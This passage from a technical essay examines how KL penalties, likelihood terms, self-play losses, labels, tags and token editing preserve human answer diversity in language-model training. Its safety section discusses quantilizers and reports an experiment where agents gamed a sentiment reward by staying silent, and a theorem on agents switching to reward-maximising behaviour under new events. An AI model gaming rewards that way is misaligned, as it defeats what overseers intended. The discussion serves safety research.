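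Suppose a model matches the twenty people in the retirement example and then starts to lose one of the ideas that only one person suggested. If the idea's frequency falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, forward KL is 0.07 and reverse KL is 0.03. At 0.005 per cent, forward KL is 0.30 and reverse KL is 0.05. If the idea vanishes, forward KL is infinite, but reverse KL stays at 0.05.

The same is true of whole groups of answers. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if a group has total frequency a among people and b in the model, forward KL is at least

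a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ).

If the combined share of the twelve one-off ideas falls from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent, forward KL is at least 2.4. Reverse KL is only 0.92 even if all twelve disappear.

The names are not settled, and Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for the divergence that most other researchers call reverse.

### What each penalty leaves of a weaker answer

RLHF normally uses reverse KL. It maximises

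E_π[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is a reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting π* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*).

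The term β · log Z doesn't depend on π, and D(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*, so the best model is π*.

A developer can instead reward the model for assigning high probability to human answers, by maximising

E_π[r] + γ · Σ p_human(y) · log π(y).

The added likelihood term is the SFT objective with weight γ, and it differs from a forward KL penalty only by a constant. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the marginal gain must be the same for every answer that people give:

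r(y) + γ · p_human(y)/π(y) = ν.

Solving for π gives

π(y) = γ · p_human(y) / (ν − r(y)),

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave, so this is a maximum.

Suppose two answers are equally common among people, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = γ = 0.1. The reference for the KL penalty is the human distribution itself. Under that penalty, the weaker answer is e^(−10) times as likely as the stronger one, which leaves it with about 0.005 per cent. With the likelihood term, ν solves

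0.05/(ν − 1) + 0.05/ν = 1.

This gives ν ≈ 1.05, and the weaker answer keeps about 4.8 per cent.

This doesn't mean that the likelihood term is a thousand times stronger. β and γ multiply different quantities, so equal weights are not equivalent. With β = 1/3, the KL penalty would leave the weaker answer with almost the same share as the likelihood term does. The two terms differ mainly in how that share changes with the gap between the two rewards.

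| Reward gap | Weaker answer's share, KL penalty with β = 1/3 | Weaker answer's share, likelihood term with γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.6% |

With the likelihood term, an answer that scores slightly worse keeps less of its probability, but one that scores much worse keeps far more. This matters if the judge sometimes gives a good human answer a very low score.

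The likelihood formula also limits how much reward the developer gives up. Multiplying the condition for ν by π(y) and adding over all answers gives E_π[r] = ν − γ. Since ν can't be lower than the highest available reward, the average reward is at most γ below that maximum. It also follows that an answer whose reward is g below the maximum keeps at least γ/(γ + g) of its human frequency.

In the retirement example, scores run from 5 to 7.8. With γ = 1, even the lowest-scoring present would keep at least 26 per cent of its human frequency, so each one-off idea would stay at 1.3 per cent or more. A human share of 26 per cent in a mixed dataset would provide the same kind of floor. The average score would be at least 6.8.

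These guarantees assume that training reaches the optimum and that the developer knows the human distribution, which a single answer per prompt doesn't reveal.

### Why models still lose variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every answer some probability, the best model under a KL penalty does too. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true in the strict sense that no answer's probability falls to zero, but an answer with a probability of 0.005 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples.

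GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that models often lose variety because the objective's optimal solution has little of it. With a commonly used penalty weight of β = 0.001, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Changing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't solve this by itself. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, a likelihood term with γ = 0.001 would leave the weaker answer with a probability of only 0.05 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the penalty's weight and on how rewards compare with reference probabilities.

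When two answers have equal rewards, either penalty keeps their relative frequencies the same as in the reference. A rare correct answer therefore stays rare relative to a common one, whatever the penalty's weight. In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts unchanged proportions, so some of this collapse may have come from the training process.

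Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. If z is the answer in this group that the reference considers most likely, every other answer y in the group receives the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

Putting this into the formula for π* makes all the good answers equally likely, so it doesn't preserve their human frequencies. On open-ended chat prompts, the number of distinct answers was 4.0 for the starting model, 3.9 after standard reinforcement learning, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the changed rewards, depending on the direction of KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the 4.6 suggests a real gain, and diversity measured with embeddings didn't recover.

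*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and says that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. A watch scoring 7.6 and an album scoring 7.4 would then be suggested almost equally often, which again may not match how often people suggest them.

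Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL disagree. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training a small model on maths, probably because forward KL kept its outputs more random than maths requires. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better with a reference built from the model's own current probabilities. This penalty discouraged the model from discarding plausible tokens without forcing it to imitate the reference closely. Both papers are about tasks with checkable answers, so neither shows which penalty better preserves the human distribution.

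### The reference may already be too narrow

In the worked example, the KL penalty used the human distribution as its reference. In practice the reference is usually a model already trained with SFT, so the penalty can preserve only the parts of the human distribution that remain after SFT. The formula for π* multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with zero probability in the reference also has zero probability in π*, at any β.

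If the reference model produces a watch 60 per cent of the time and never produces the twelve one-off ideas, a heavier penalty keeps the trained model closer to that distribution. Olmo 3's Think model had lost 62 per cent of its base model's semantic diversity by the end of SFT, so penalising divergence from that SFT model would preserve a narrow distribution. Using the base model as the reference would preserve more variety, but it would also preserve the base model's tendency to continue a question with more questions.

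A reward can correct the reference if it includes information about people. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows how to choose a reward that moves the reference exactly to a desired distribution. For the human distribution, that reward is

r(y) = β · log( p_human(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which is positive for answers the reference gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. But the developer would need to know the human frequencies, and no finite reward restores an answer that the reference never gives.

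A reference can also be too narrow because it imitates demonstrations too confidently. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by keeping an imitator's average action fixed and shrinking the variation around it. As the variation approached zero, the KL penalty and the training updates became extremely large, and learning became unstable or stopped. The average action reached 60 per cent of the best possible performance, so poor imitation was not the only problem. A developer who fits a reference too tightly to a few human answers could have the same problem.

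### Adding human text to the loss

OpenAI used a likelihood term in InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. One version of the model maximised

E_π[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[ log π(x) ],

where x is text from the pre-training data. OpenAI had found that RLHF made the model worse at some public language benchmarks. The extra term greatly reduced those losses without lowering the ratings that people gave to its answers.

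This is an early example of keeping human text in reward training without using it as answers. It has limited relevance to the retirement example, because a model can predict web documents well without offering fifteen presents when somebody asks for one.

Developers can also add a likelihood term to a preference loss. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, describe one called sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC. For a preferred answer y_w, a rejected answer y_l and an answer y_SFT from the fine-tuning data, the model minimises

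max( 0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l) ) − λ · log π(y_SFT).

The first part depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one declines faster. The likelihood term keeps the model from lowering the loss this way at the expense of the fine-tuning answers. Once the log probability of y_w exceeds that of y_l by the margin δ, the first part is zero for that pair and only the likelihood term still affects training. This term keeps the model near the human distribution if people wrote the fine-tuning answers, but it preserves another model's habits if that model wrote them.

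### Changing what self-play aims for

SPIN, which always prefers the human answer to the model's own, became unstable over repeated rounds in later tests. Alami and colleagues tried to steady it with a second KL penalty, towards the starting model. They replaced the divergence from the previous round's model with

α · D(π ‖ π_prev) + (1 − α) · D(π ‖ π_start).

Apart from a constant, this equals the divergence from a single reference proportional to π_prev^α · π_start^(1−α), so the developer can use the ordinary SPIN loss with this mixed reference.

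They tested the method on Gemma 2B with α = 0.95, after finding that values below 0.8 kept the model too close to its starting point. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. In that run, they drew the rejected answers from the two most recent models, as SPIN's published code does. When they used only the most recent model, the average barely changed, from 46.63 to 46.69. The comparison with ordinary SPIN is less precise. It is a chart of chat scores by subject, where the new method does better in the humanities and sciences.

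*Triplets Better Than Pairs* takes a different approach. As SPIN's model approaches the target answers, the advantage of those answers disappears and leaves training with little direction. The new method, T-SPIN, therefore adds a third answer, y_0, from the starting model. With y for the target answer and y′ for the latest model's answer, it minimises

E[ ℓ( a · log π(y) − a · log π(y′) ) + b · ℓ( a · log π(y′) − a · log π(y_0) ) ],

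where ℓ is the loss function from SPIN and the weights were a = 1 and, after the first round, b = 0.1. The latest model's answer should beat the starting model's even when it has become as good as the target. The loss also has no reference model. In SPIN, the reference allowed a target answer to earn a higher reward than the model's own answer while remaining less probable, which happened for nearly half of the examples.

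The table shows Zephyr-7B's results on ten benchmarks. Both self-play methods used 50,000 target answers, while SFT used 200,000.

| Training | Average | Following instructions | School maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.6 | 2.8 | 25.9 |
| SFT | 42.0 | 19.3 | 42.3 |
| SPIN, best round | 41.1 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| SPIN, last round | 40.6 | 22.9 | 35.5 |
| T-SPIN, last round | 43.5 | 31.1 | 40.7 |
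| T-SPIN without y_0, last round | 41.8 | 23.2 | 38.1 |

T-SPIN improved in every round, while SPIN's average score peaked in the third of five rounds. But the benchmarks don't measure variety. The target answers in both this study and the one by Alami and colleagues also came from UltraChat200k, the same model-written dialogues used in the original SPIN experiment.

Neither method necessarily stops at the human distribution. Suppose people wrote the target answers and the model already matches their distribution. The part of the loss that compares target and model answers is then lowest when the new model's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's. In SPIN, the reference is the previous model, which matches the human distribution, so the model doesn't change.

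With the mixed reference, the new model moves back towards the starting model. Suppose the starting model in the retirement example gave each one-off idea 0.01 per cent of the time instead of never. At α = 0.95, a full round of training would lower each of those ideas' share of answers from 5 to 4.3 per cent and raise the watch's share from 15 to 19 per cent. A developer whose starting model outscores people might accept that compromise.

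T-SPIN has no reference model, so the same part of its loss is lowest when the model gives every human answer the same probability. The comparison with y_0 adds a weaker push towards answers that people give more often than the starting model does. Together, the two parts could preserve a lot of variety without matching how often people give each answer. This calculation assumes full training, and a few rounds may stop well short of these targets.

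### Fine-tuning losses that preserve variety

A developer can also change the SFT loss. In principle, ordinary SFT teaches the model to match the distribution of the training answers. In practice, the model's answers can become less varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in a small dataset and forgetting some of what it learned in pre-training (*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*).

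An earlier method called GEM addresses forgetting. For each token, it minimises

−E_data[ log π ] + E_(π_T)[ log π ],

where π_T is the model's own distribution at a temperature T below 1, which training treats as fixed. The first part is the usual SFT loss. The second lowers the probability of tokens that the model already favours, so it doesn't become too confident.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM gives the same training updates as fitting π_T, rather than π, to the data. At the optimum, π_T matches the data and π is a flatter version of it. Suppose 99 per cent of the training answers use one token and 1 per cent another. With T = 0.7, the fully trained model would give the rarer token 3.9 per cent of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would bring it back to 1 per cent, which is the human frequency if people wrote the data. GEM could therefore offset the loss of rarer tokens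 that low temperatures cause, though Klypa and Cherednichenko note that real fine-tuning doesn't reach this optimum.

Their own loss, TOFU, adds more emphasis on rare patterns. It multiplies each of GEM's updates by

g(p) = (1 − p)^k − k · p · (1 − p)^(k−1) · log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token and k controls the emphasis. With k = 1, a token to which the model gives 90 per cent gets about a fifth of the normal weight, while one at 10 per cent gets slightly more than the normal weight. The model spends less effort on tokens it already predicts well.

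They compared the losses on six models. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-13B, which had only been pre-trained. Overlap measures how much wording the answers to one prompt share, so lower overlap means more varied answers. A model judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Training loss | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
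| No fine-tuning | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

TOFU's answers overlapped less than those from ordinary SFT or GEM for all six models. TOFU also had the highest scores on NoveltyBench, which counts answers that differ in meaning, so the added variety is in meaning as well as wording. An older loss, λ-PR, produced even less overlap, but its quality scores were mostly between 2 and 3.

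In maths, TOFU made a model more likely to find a right answer at least once in several attempts, but often less accurate on any one attempt. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths, that chance rose from 82 to 88 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 60 to 47 per cent.

This is good evidence that some of the lost variety comes from the loss function and not from the answers. But the main experiments used Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and didn't compare the outputs with human frequencies. TOFU doesn't aim to match any particular distribution, so it can increase variety without bringing a model closer to the human distribution. The study also stopped after SFT, so it's unclear how much of the extra variety would survive reinforcement learning.

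### Does staying close to people make a model safer?

Another argument for a human reference is safety. No judge is perfect, so a model that maximises a judge's score may find something that scores well but does harm. If people rarely do anything catastrophic, a model that stays close to human behaviour should rarely do so either.

Jessica Taylor made this argument precise in 2016 with the quantilizer. It ranks the actions people might take by estimated value, then samples from the best fraction q in the same proportions as people would. An action in that group is 1/q times as likely as it is among people, and every other action gets zero probability. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human level, provided the harm is never negative. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. At q = 1 per cent, a disaster that people cause once in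 a million actions would happen at most once in 10,000.

The limit applies to one choice, which could be a whole plan. If the system instead chose from the top 1 per cent separately at each of three steps, the factor could reach a million.

A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer at the same average distance from human behaviour. The reverse KL divergence of the 1 per cent quantilizer from human behaviour is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats. A different policy at the same distance could take an action 38 per cent of the time that humans take one time in a million.

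However, the quantilizer does little to preserve variety. If it took the best quarter of the twenty retirement suggestions, it would offer at most five of the fifteen presents.

The argument also assumes that the system can sample from human behaviour, but in practice it has only a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such an imitator may provide little protection. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

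Their main theorem covers situations unlike any in the training data. It assumes an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable explanation of human behaviour, and more to simpler ones. One explanation is that people act normally until a certain new event occurs and then do whatever maximises the reward. Until the event happens, this fits the data exactly as well as the explanation that people always act normally. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give it a weight of about 2^(−20) relative to the usual explanation. An agent can then switch to the reward-maximising behaviour with a one-time increase of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in its KL divergence from the imitator.

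More demonstrations help very little here. They rule out switches tied to events that have already occurred, but not switches tied to simple new events, and the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained agents to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded them for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The reference model was the base version of Mixtral, and each agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. These agents used much of the budget at the start, and staying silent after that used little more of it. In longer conversations, silence was about as common or more common, even though the budget per token was smaller.

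A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that would occur about once in 22,000 times under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would go this way, so the agents were probably further from people than from the imitator. A model judge preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agents' 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat agents' 89 per cent of the time.

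The experiment shows that a KL budget can allow simple behaviour that few people would choose, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. Mixtral had learned from general text rather than trusted teachers, and nobody measured how often real teachers stay silent. The theorem also implies little about familiar prompts, where an imitator has relevant examples.

Replacing the KL penalty with a likelihood term on actual human answers would not solve the problem. In the earlier example, the two human answers have rewards of 1 and 0. If the model finds an answer that no person gives, with a reward of 2, then at γ = 0.1 the human answers keep 5 and 2.5 per cent of the probability, and the new answer gets the other 92.5 per cent. The likelihood term keeps some probability on the human answers but does little to discourage other answers. A reverse KL penalty towards the true human distribution would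 exclude the new answer. A developer who wants both kinds of protection would therefore need both terms, and the KL term would still rely on an imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. In that case, any agent kept within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of real people.

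The theory guarantees that requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

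## Can human text stay in training without being the answer to copy?

Developers can also keep human text in training and change how the model uses it. They can label the text as weaker, take only its topics, replace a few of its words, or keep the prompts people write and have a model answer them.

### Labelling weaker text

A label can tell the model which training text is weak:

1. A judge scores each piece of training text.
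2. The developer puts a label such as "low" or "high" in front of it.
3. The model trains on all the text and learns what tends to follow each label.
4. When people use the model, the developer puts "high" in front of its answer.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this approach to CTRL, a 2019 model that learned from documents with their source marked at the start. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues called it conditional training and used it to make models less offensive. They labeled every sentence as good or bad with an automatic toxicity classifier and trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch. When they asked the model for good text, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels.

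They also tried deleting the bad documents and repeating the rest. This worked well against toxicity, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, which they used as a rough standard of general ability. Labels mostly avoided this problem, although deletion did better on a programming benchmark. Labels slightly reduced the variety of words in the model's output.

A loss of variety is what the mathematics predicts. If the model learns its training data exactly, then

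p(y | x, high) = p(y | x) · P(high | x, y) / P(high | x).

With a fixed pass mark, asking for "high" gives the same distribution as deleting every answer below the mark. In the retirement example, if the developer labels the twenty human answers "low" and the model's twenty "high", asking for "high" produces three ideas, with the watch making up 60 per cent of answers. Asking for "low" produces all fifteen ideas at their human frequencies. The human distribution remains in the model, but users don't see it by default.

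The developer can still draw on it by asking for "low" a quarter of the time. Each one-off idea would then return in 1.25 per cent of answers, and the average score would fall from 7.5 to about 7.1. An SFT mixture with a quarter human text would do the same, but labels let the developer change the proportion without retraining. A real network might also learn to write "high" answers about ideas it has seen only under "low", which would be better still, but Korbak and colleagues didn't test this.

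In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to much larger models at NVIDIA. A language model rated each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then combined the ratings into one of five labels. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, labelling the maths and code documents raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. In a related experiment, the developers continued training an existing model, and the benefit disappeared if they left out the label when using it.

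One of their tests resembles the case of a developer whose model is already better than some of its data. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1 per cent on GSM8K, the school maths test. Further training on a specialised maths dataset lowered this to 78.3 per cent without labels and 87.5 per cent with them, so labels reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

The gains in SFT were smaller, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute this to SFT data varying less in quality. Comparing examples in pairs instead of scoring them singly increased the gain on one of the datasets from 1.7 to 2.4 points. The benchmarks measure correctness, so they don't show how labels affect variety. The labels also describe quality, not authorship, so the gains aren't specifically evidence about human text.

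A developer could instead label each answer as human-written or model-written. Asking the model for a human-written answer would then sample from the human distribution directly, without depending on a judge.

### Keeping the spread of topics

Quality labels leave the developer choosing between good answers and varied ones. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to get both by separating what an answer is about from how it is written. If z is a short description of the content, the probability of an answer is

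P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z).

R determines which content the model chooses, and Q determines how it turns that content into an answer. Ordinary SFT changes both. Annotation-anchored training tries to keep R from pre-training and change only Q:

1. Before pre-training, a language model writes tags for each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
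2. In post-training, every example consists of a prompt, tags for the answer, and the answer. The loss counts only the answer, so training doesn't directly push the model towards the tags in this narrower dataset.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes its own tags first and then an answer to fit them. The user sees only the answer.

Training on the answers can still shift R, because it changes weights that the model uses to choose tags. To keep the format stable, Springer and colleagues also trained on the tag names, but not the tags' contents, in 0.3 per cent of examples.

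The reported loss of diversity is six times smaller with anchored training than with SFT. This figure comes from one model size and one test, in which models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labels each story's location, genre and six other features, and the diversity score is the average entropy of those labels. The last column below divides the loss under SFT by the loss under anchored training.

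| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Anchored | Ratio of losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 3.7 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 6.5 |

The ratio is sensitive to small changes in score because the anchored model's loss is so small. If the largest anchored model had scored 8.20 instead of 8.30, the ratio would be 4.7. The gap between the anchored and SFT models at temperature 1 also depends on the judge, and was 0.7 instead of 1.4 when GPT-5.4 labelled the stories. The anchored model was still more varied at every temperature tested, so the improvement looks real even if "six times" is too precise.

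Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of SFT at every size. The anchored models' stories were more varied at the same rated quality. However, the same Qwen model wrote the tags, labelled the stories and rated their quality. Some of the published examples are also hard to follow. One introduces a woman called Amira and a shadowy figure, then gives their names as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

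Springer and colleagues also tested whether training on narrow answers still makes a model's output narrow. They fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With SFT, the variety of the output followed the variety of the data. With anchoring, it depended much less on the data, and it hardly changed when they varied the narrator's persona instead of the topic. If this holds for other tasks, a developer could train on a narrow set of high-scoring answers without making the model's output equally narrow.

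The method has to start in pre-training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with tags only in post-training scored 7.06, closer to SFT's 6.64 than to the full method's 7.67. Leaving out the tags when using the model also removed most or all of the benefit. Tagging the pre-training text took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pre-train the largest model. The developer can reuse the tags for other models, so the tagging time matters less for larger ones.

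Whether anchoring helps in the retirement example depends on why the one-off ideas score badly. If people described good presents carelessly, the model could keep the ideas and describe them well. But if the judge dislikes the presents themselves, keeping them will still lower the score.

Anchoring also preserves how often topics appear in web documents, which may differ from how often people would give each answer. For example, a page about retirement presents may be an advertisement for watches. The tags would also need to name the present, since a tag such as "topic: retirement" doesn't distinguish a watch from a voucher.

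### Replacing only the predictable words

Token editing keeps nearly all of the human wording. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, after testing what happens when model-written text replaces human text. They pre-trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 50 billion tokens, with human text from Dolma, a large public collection, and synthetic text from Cosmopedia, which a Mixtral model wrote. They also trained a 237-million-parameter OLMo model on the same kinds of mixture.

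| Synthetic share | GPT-2 perplexity, Wikipedia | GPT-2 perplexity, European Parliament speeches | GPT-2 accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24.3 | 30.7 | 41.7% | 33.7% |
| 25% | 25.9 | 35.0 | 40.7% | 33.6% |
| 50% | 27.6 | 42.0 | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 30.7 | 56.3 | 41.2% | 32.8% |
| 100% | 46.1 | 129.8 | 40.3% | 32.7% |

The accuracy columns are averages over several question-answering tasks. Removing the last quarter of the human text raised perplexity far more than removing the first quarter, but accuracy hardly changed. On one set of easy science questions, both models did best with no human text.

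Cosmopedia mostly contains new text written from prompts, so it has less human content than rewritten web pages do. This difference may explain why the perplexity results seem to conflict with the finding that training on a mixture with about 30 per cent rewritten pages produces better models. Choosing the synthetic documents that most resembled human text didn't fix the problem. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change human text without replacing it.

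Their method uses an existing model, Llama 3 8B, to calculate the probability of each token given the text before it:

- If the probability is below 99 per cent, the token stays.
- If it is 99 per cent or higher, the model draws a new token from its eight most likely choices.

Llama reads the text once and doesn't write whole documents, so the method takes little compute. It also preserves rare content, because a surprising name or date usually has a low probability and stays as the person wrote it. The method keeps spelling mistakes and weak ideas for the same reason.

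The rule as written changes almost nothing. When a token has a probability of at least 99 per cent, a new draw at ordinary temperature gives the same token at least 99 per cent of the time. In the biomedical text, 27 per cent of tokens had a probability above 90 per cent. Even if all of them passed the threshold, fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000 would change. One published example shortens a seven-word phrase to three words, which one-for-one replacement can't do, so the actual procedure may have differed from the rule.

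The measured gains are small as well. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on edited text raised its average score from 32.75 to 33.11. In SFT, the gains were between 0.25 and 0.47 points. The largest gains came from continued pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter model, which raised the average from 38.8 to 40.9 in biomedicine and from 47.9 to 50.2 in finance. But in a separate biomedical test with the same threshold, the average was only 38.7. If the two tests used the same set-up, the gain in biomedicine is no larger than the variation between runs.

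The theoretical result concerns linear regression with T data points, d parameters and noise variance σ². If a developer replaces all the labels in every round, the expected error after n rounds is

n · σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each round changes only some of the labels, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues claim that the error never exceeds

2σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The proof assumes that no label changes more than once. It also treats the model's predictions as reproducing the noise in the original labels exactly, which they don't when there are more data points than parameters.

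This second step makes the limit too low. The averaging example from the theory section shows the problem, because it behaves like the paper's regression with one parameter and a large sample. Suppose a developer has n human measurements, replaces half of them with samples from the first model, retrains, and then replaces the other half with samples from the second model. The expected squared error is then 2.69/n, above the claimed limit of 2/n. If the developer instead replaces the measurements in many small groups, the error approaches 4.4/n.

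The error is still bounded, so the broader conclusion holds as long as each item changes only once. If later rounds can change the same items again, eventually no human measurements remain, and the error grows without limit, as it does in the replace regime. The language-model experiments edited each dataset once, so they don't test repeated editing.

For a developer whose model outscores people, the bigger problem is that token editing doesn't improve weak answers much. In the retirement example, it would keep all fifteen ideas in the data and leave the average score at about 6.

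### Keeping the prompts and replacing the answers

The opposite approach discards every human answer and keeps only the prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* starts with a million conversations between people and chatbots. It removes conversations flagged as toxic, takes the first user message from each of the rest, and deletes duplicates. This leaves 453,889 prompts, which Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B answers.

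Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on the best of the chatbots' original answers, and 6.82 after training on Llama 405B's new answers to the same prompts. But the original answers also came from models, so this doesn't show how well the model would have scored after training on human answers.

As reported earlier, human prompts also beat model-written prompts when the datasets were the same size, but some of the gain may come from selecting better answers. To match the smallest rival dataset, the researchers kept the 49,052 examples that a model rated highest, about a ninth of their collection, instead of choosing them at random. At full size, the human prompts gave better results for three of four models. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with the strongest rival dataset.

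Real prompts can make a dataset's answers more varied because they record what different people want to know and the circumstances they mention. A model will probably suggest different presents to someone whose colleague keeps bees and someone who has only ten pounds to spend. But prompts don't record how differently people would answer the same question. If a thousand users ask for a retirement present without giving details, the model can still suggest a watch to 600 of them.

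Deleting duplicates also discards information about how often people ask each question. Prompts reflect the people who wrote them. The study's Japanese dataset consisted of the English prompts, translated into Japanese, and answers that models wrote in Japanese. Models trained on it followed Japanese instructions well but lacked knowledge specific to Japanese culture. Prompts from Japanese users might have covered more of that culture, but the models writing the answers could only have supplied what they knew.

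### How much stays human

The table shows what each method would do in the retirement example if it worked as intended.

| Method | What stays human | Result in the retirement example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human prompts with model answers | The prompt | Three ideas, with an average score of 7.5 |
| Annotation-anchored training | The spread of topics in human documents | Potentially many ideas, at web frequencies |
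| Token editing | Most of the wording | Fifteen ideas, with an average score of about 6 |
| Quality labels | The whole text, under a label | Three ideas under "high", or fifteen under "low" |

Rephrased web text falls between anchoring and token editing, because it keeps a document's content but not its wording.

Developers can combine some of these methods. They could train on real users' prompts, with human answers under one label and model answers under another. Unlike anchoring, this doesn't require new pre-training. The human answers could supply the missing ideas and show how often people give them, but developers would need several human answers to the same or similar prompts.

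## How human is the text now collected as human?

To collect several human answers to one prompt, a developer has to ask several people, and some of them will pass the question on to a chatbot. That defeats the purpose of an anchor, which works only if it comes from outside the loop. If a model wrote a share c of the supposedly human items, a nominal human share of h is really an effective human share of

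h(1 − c).

If half of the training data in the retirement example is meant to be human, but a third of that half came from a model with the same habits as the developer's own, the effective human share is only one third. The guaranteed minimum for each one-off idea then falls from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. A watch also appears in 30 per cent of the supposedly human answers instead of 15. If the developer held some of those answers back to measure drift, a model that suggested watches twice as often as people do would appear to match them.

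Model-written answers mislabeled as human do less harm in ordinary training data, because a good answer is useful whoever wrote it. Answers kept to prevent collapse are valuable because people wrote them, so a model's answer adds nothing to that set, however good it is.

### Crowd workers

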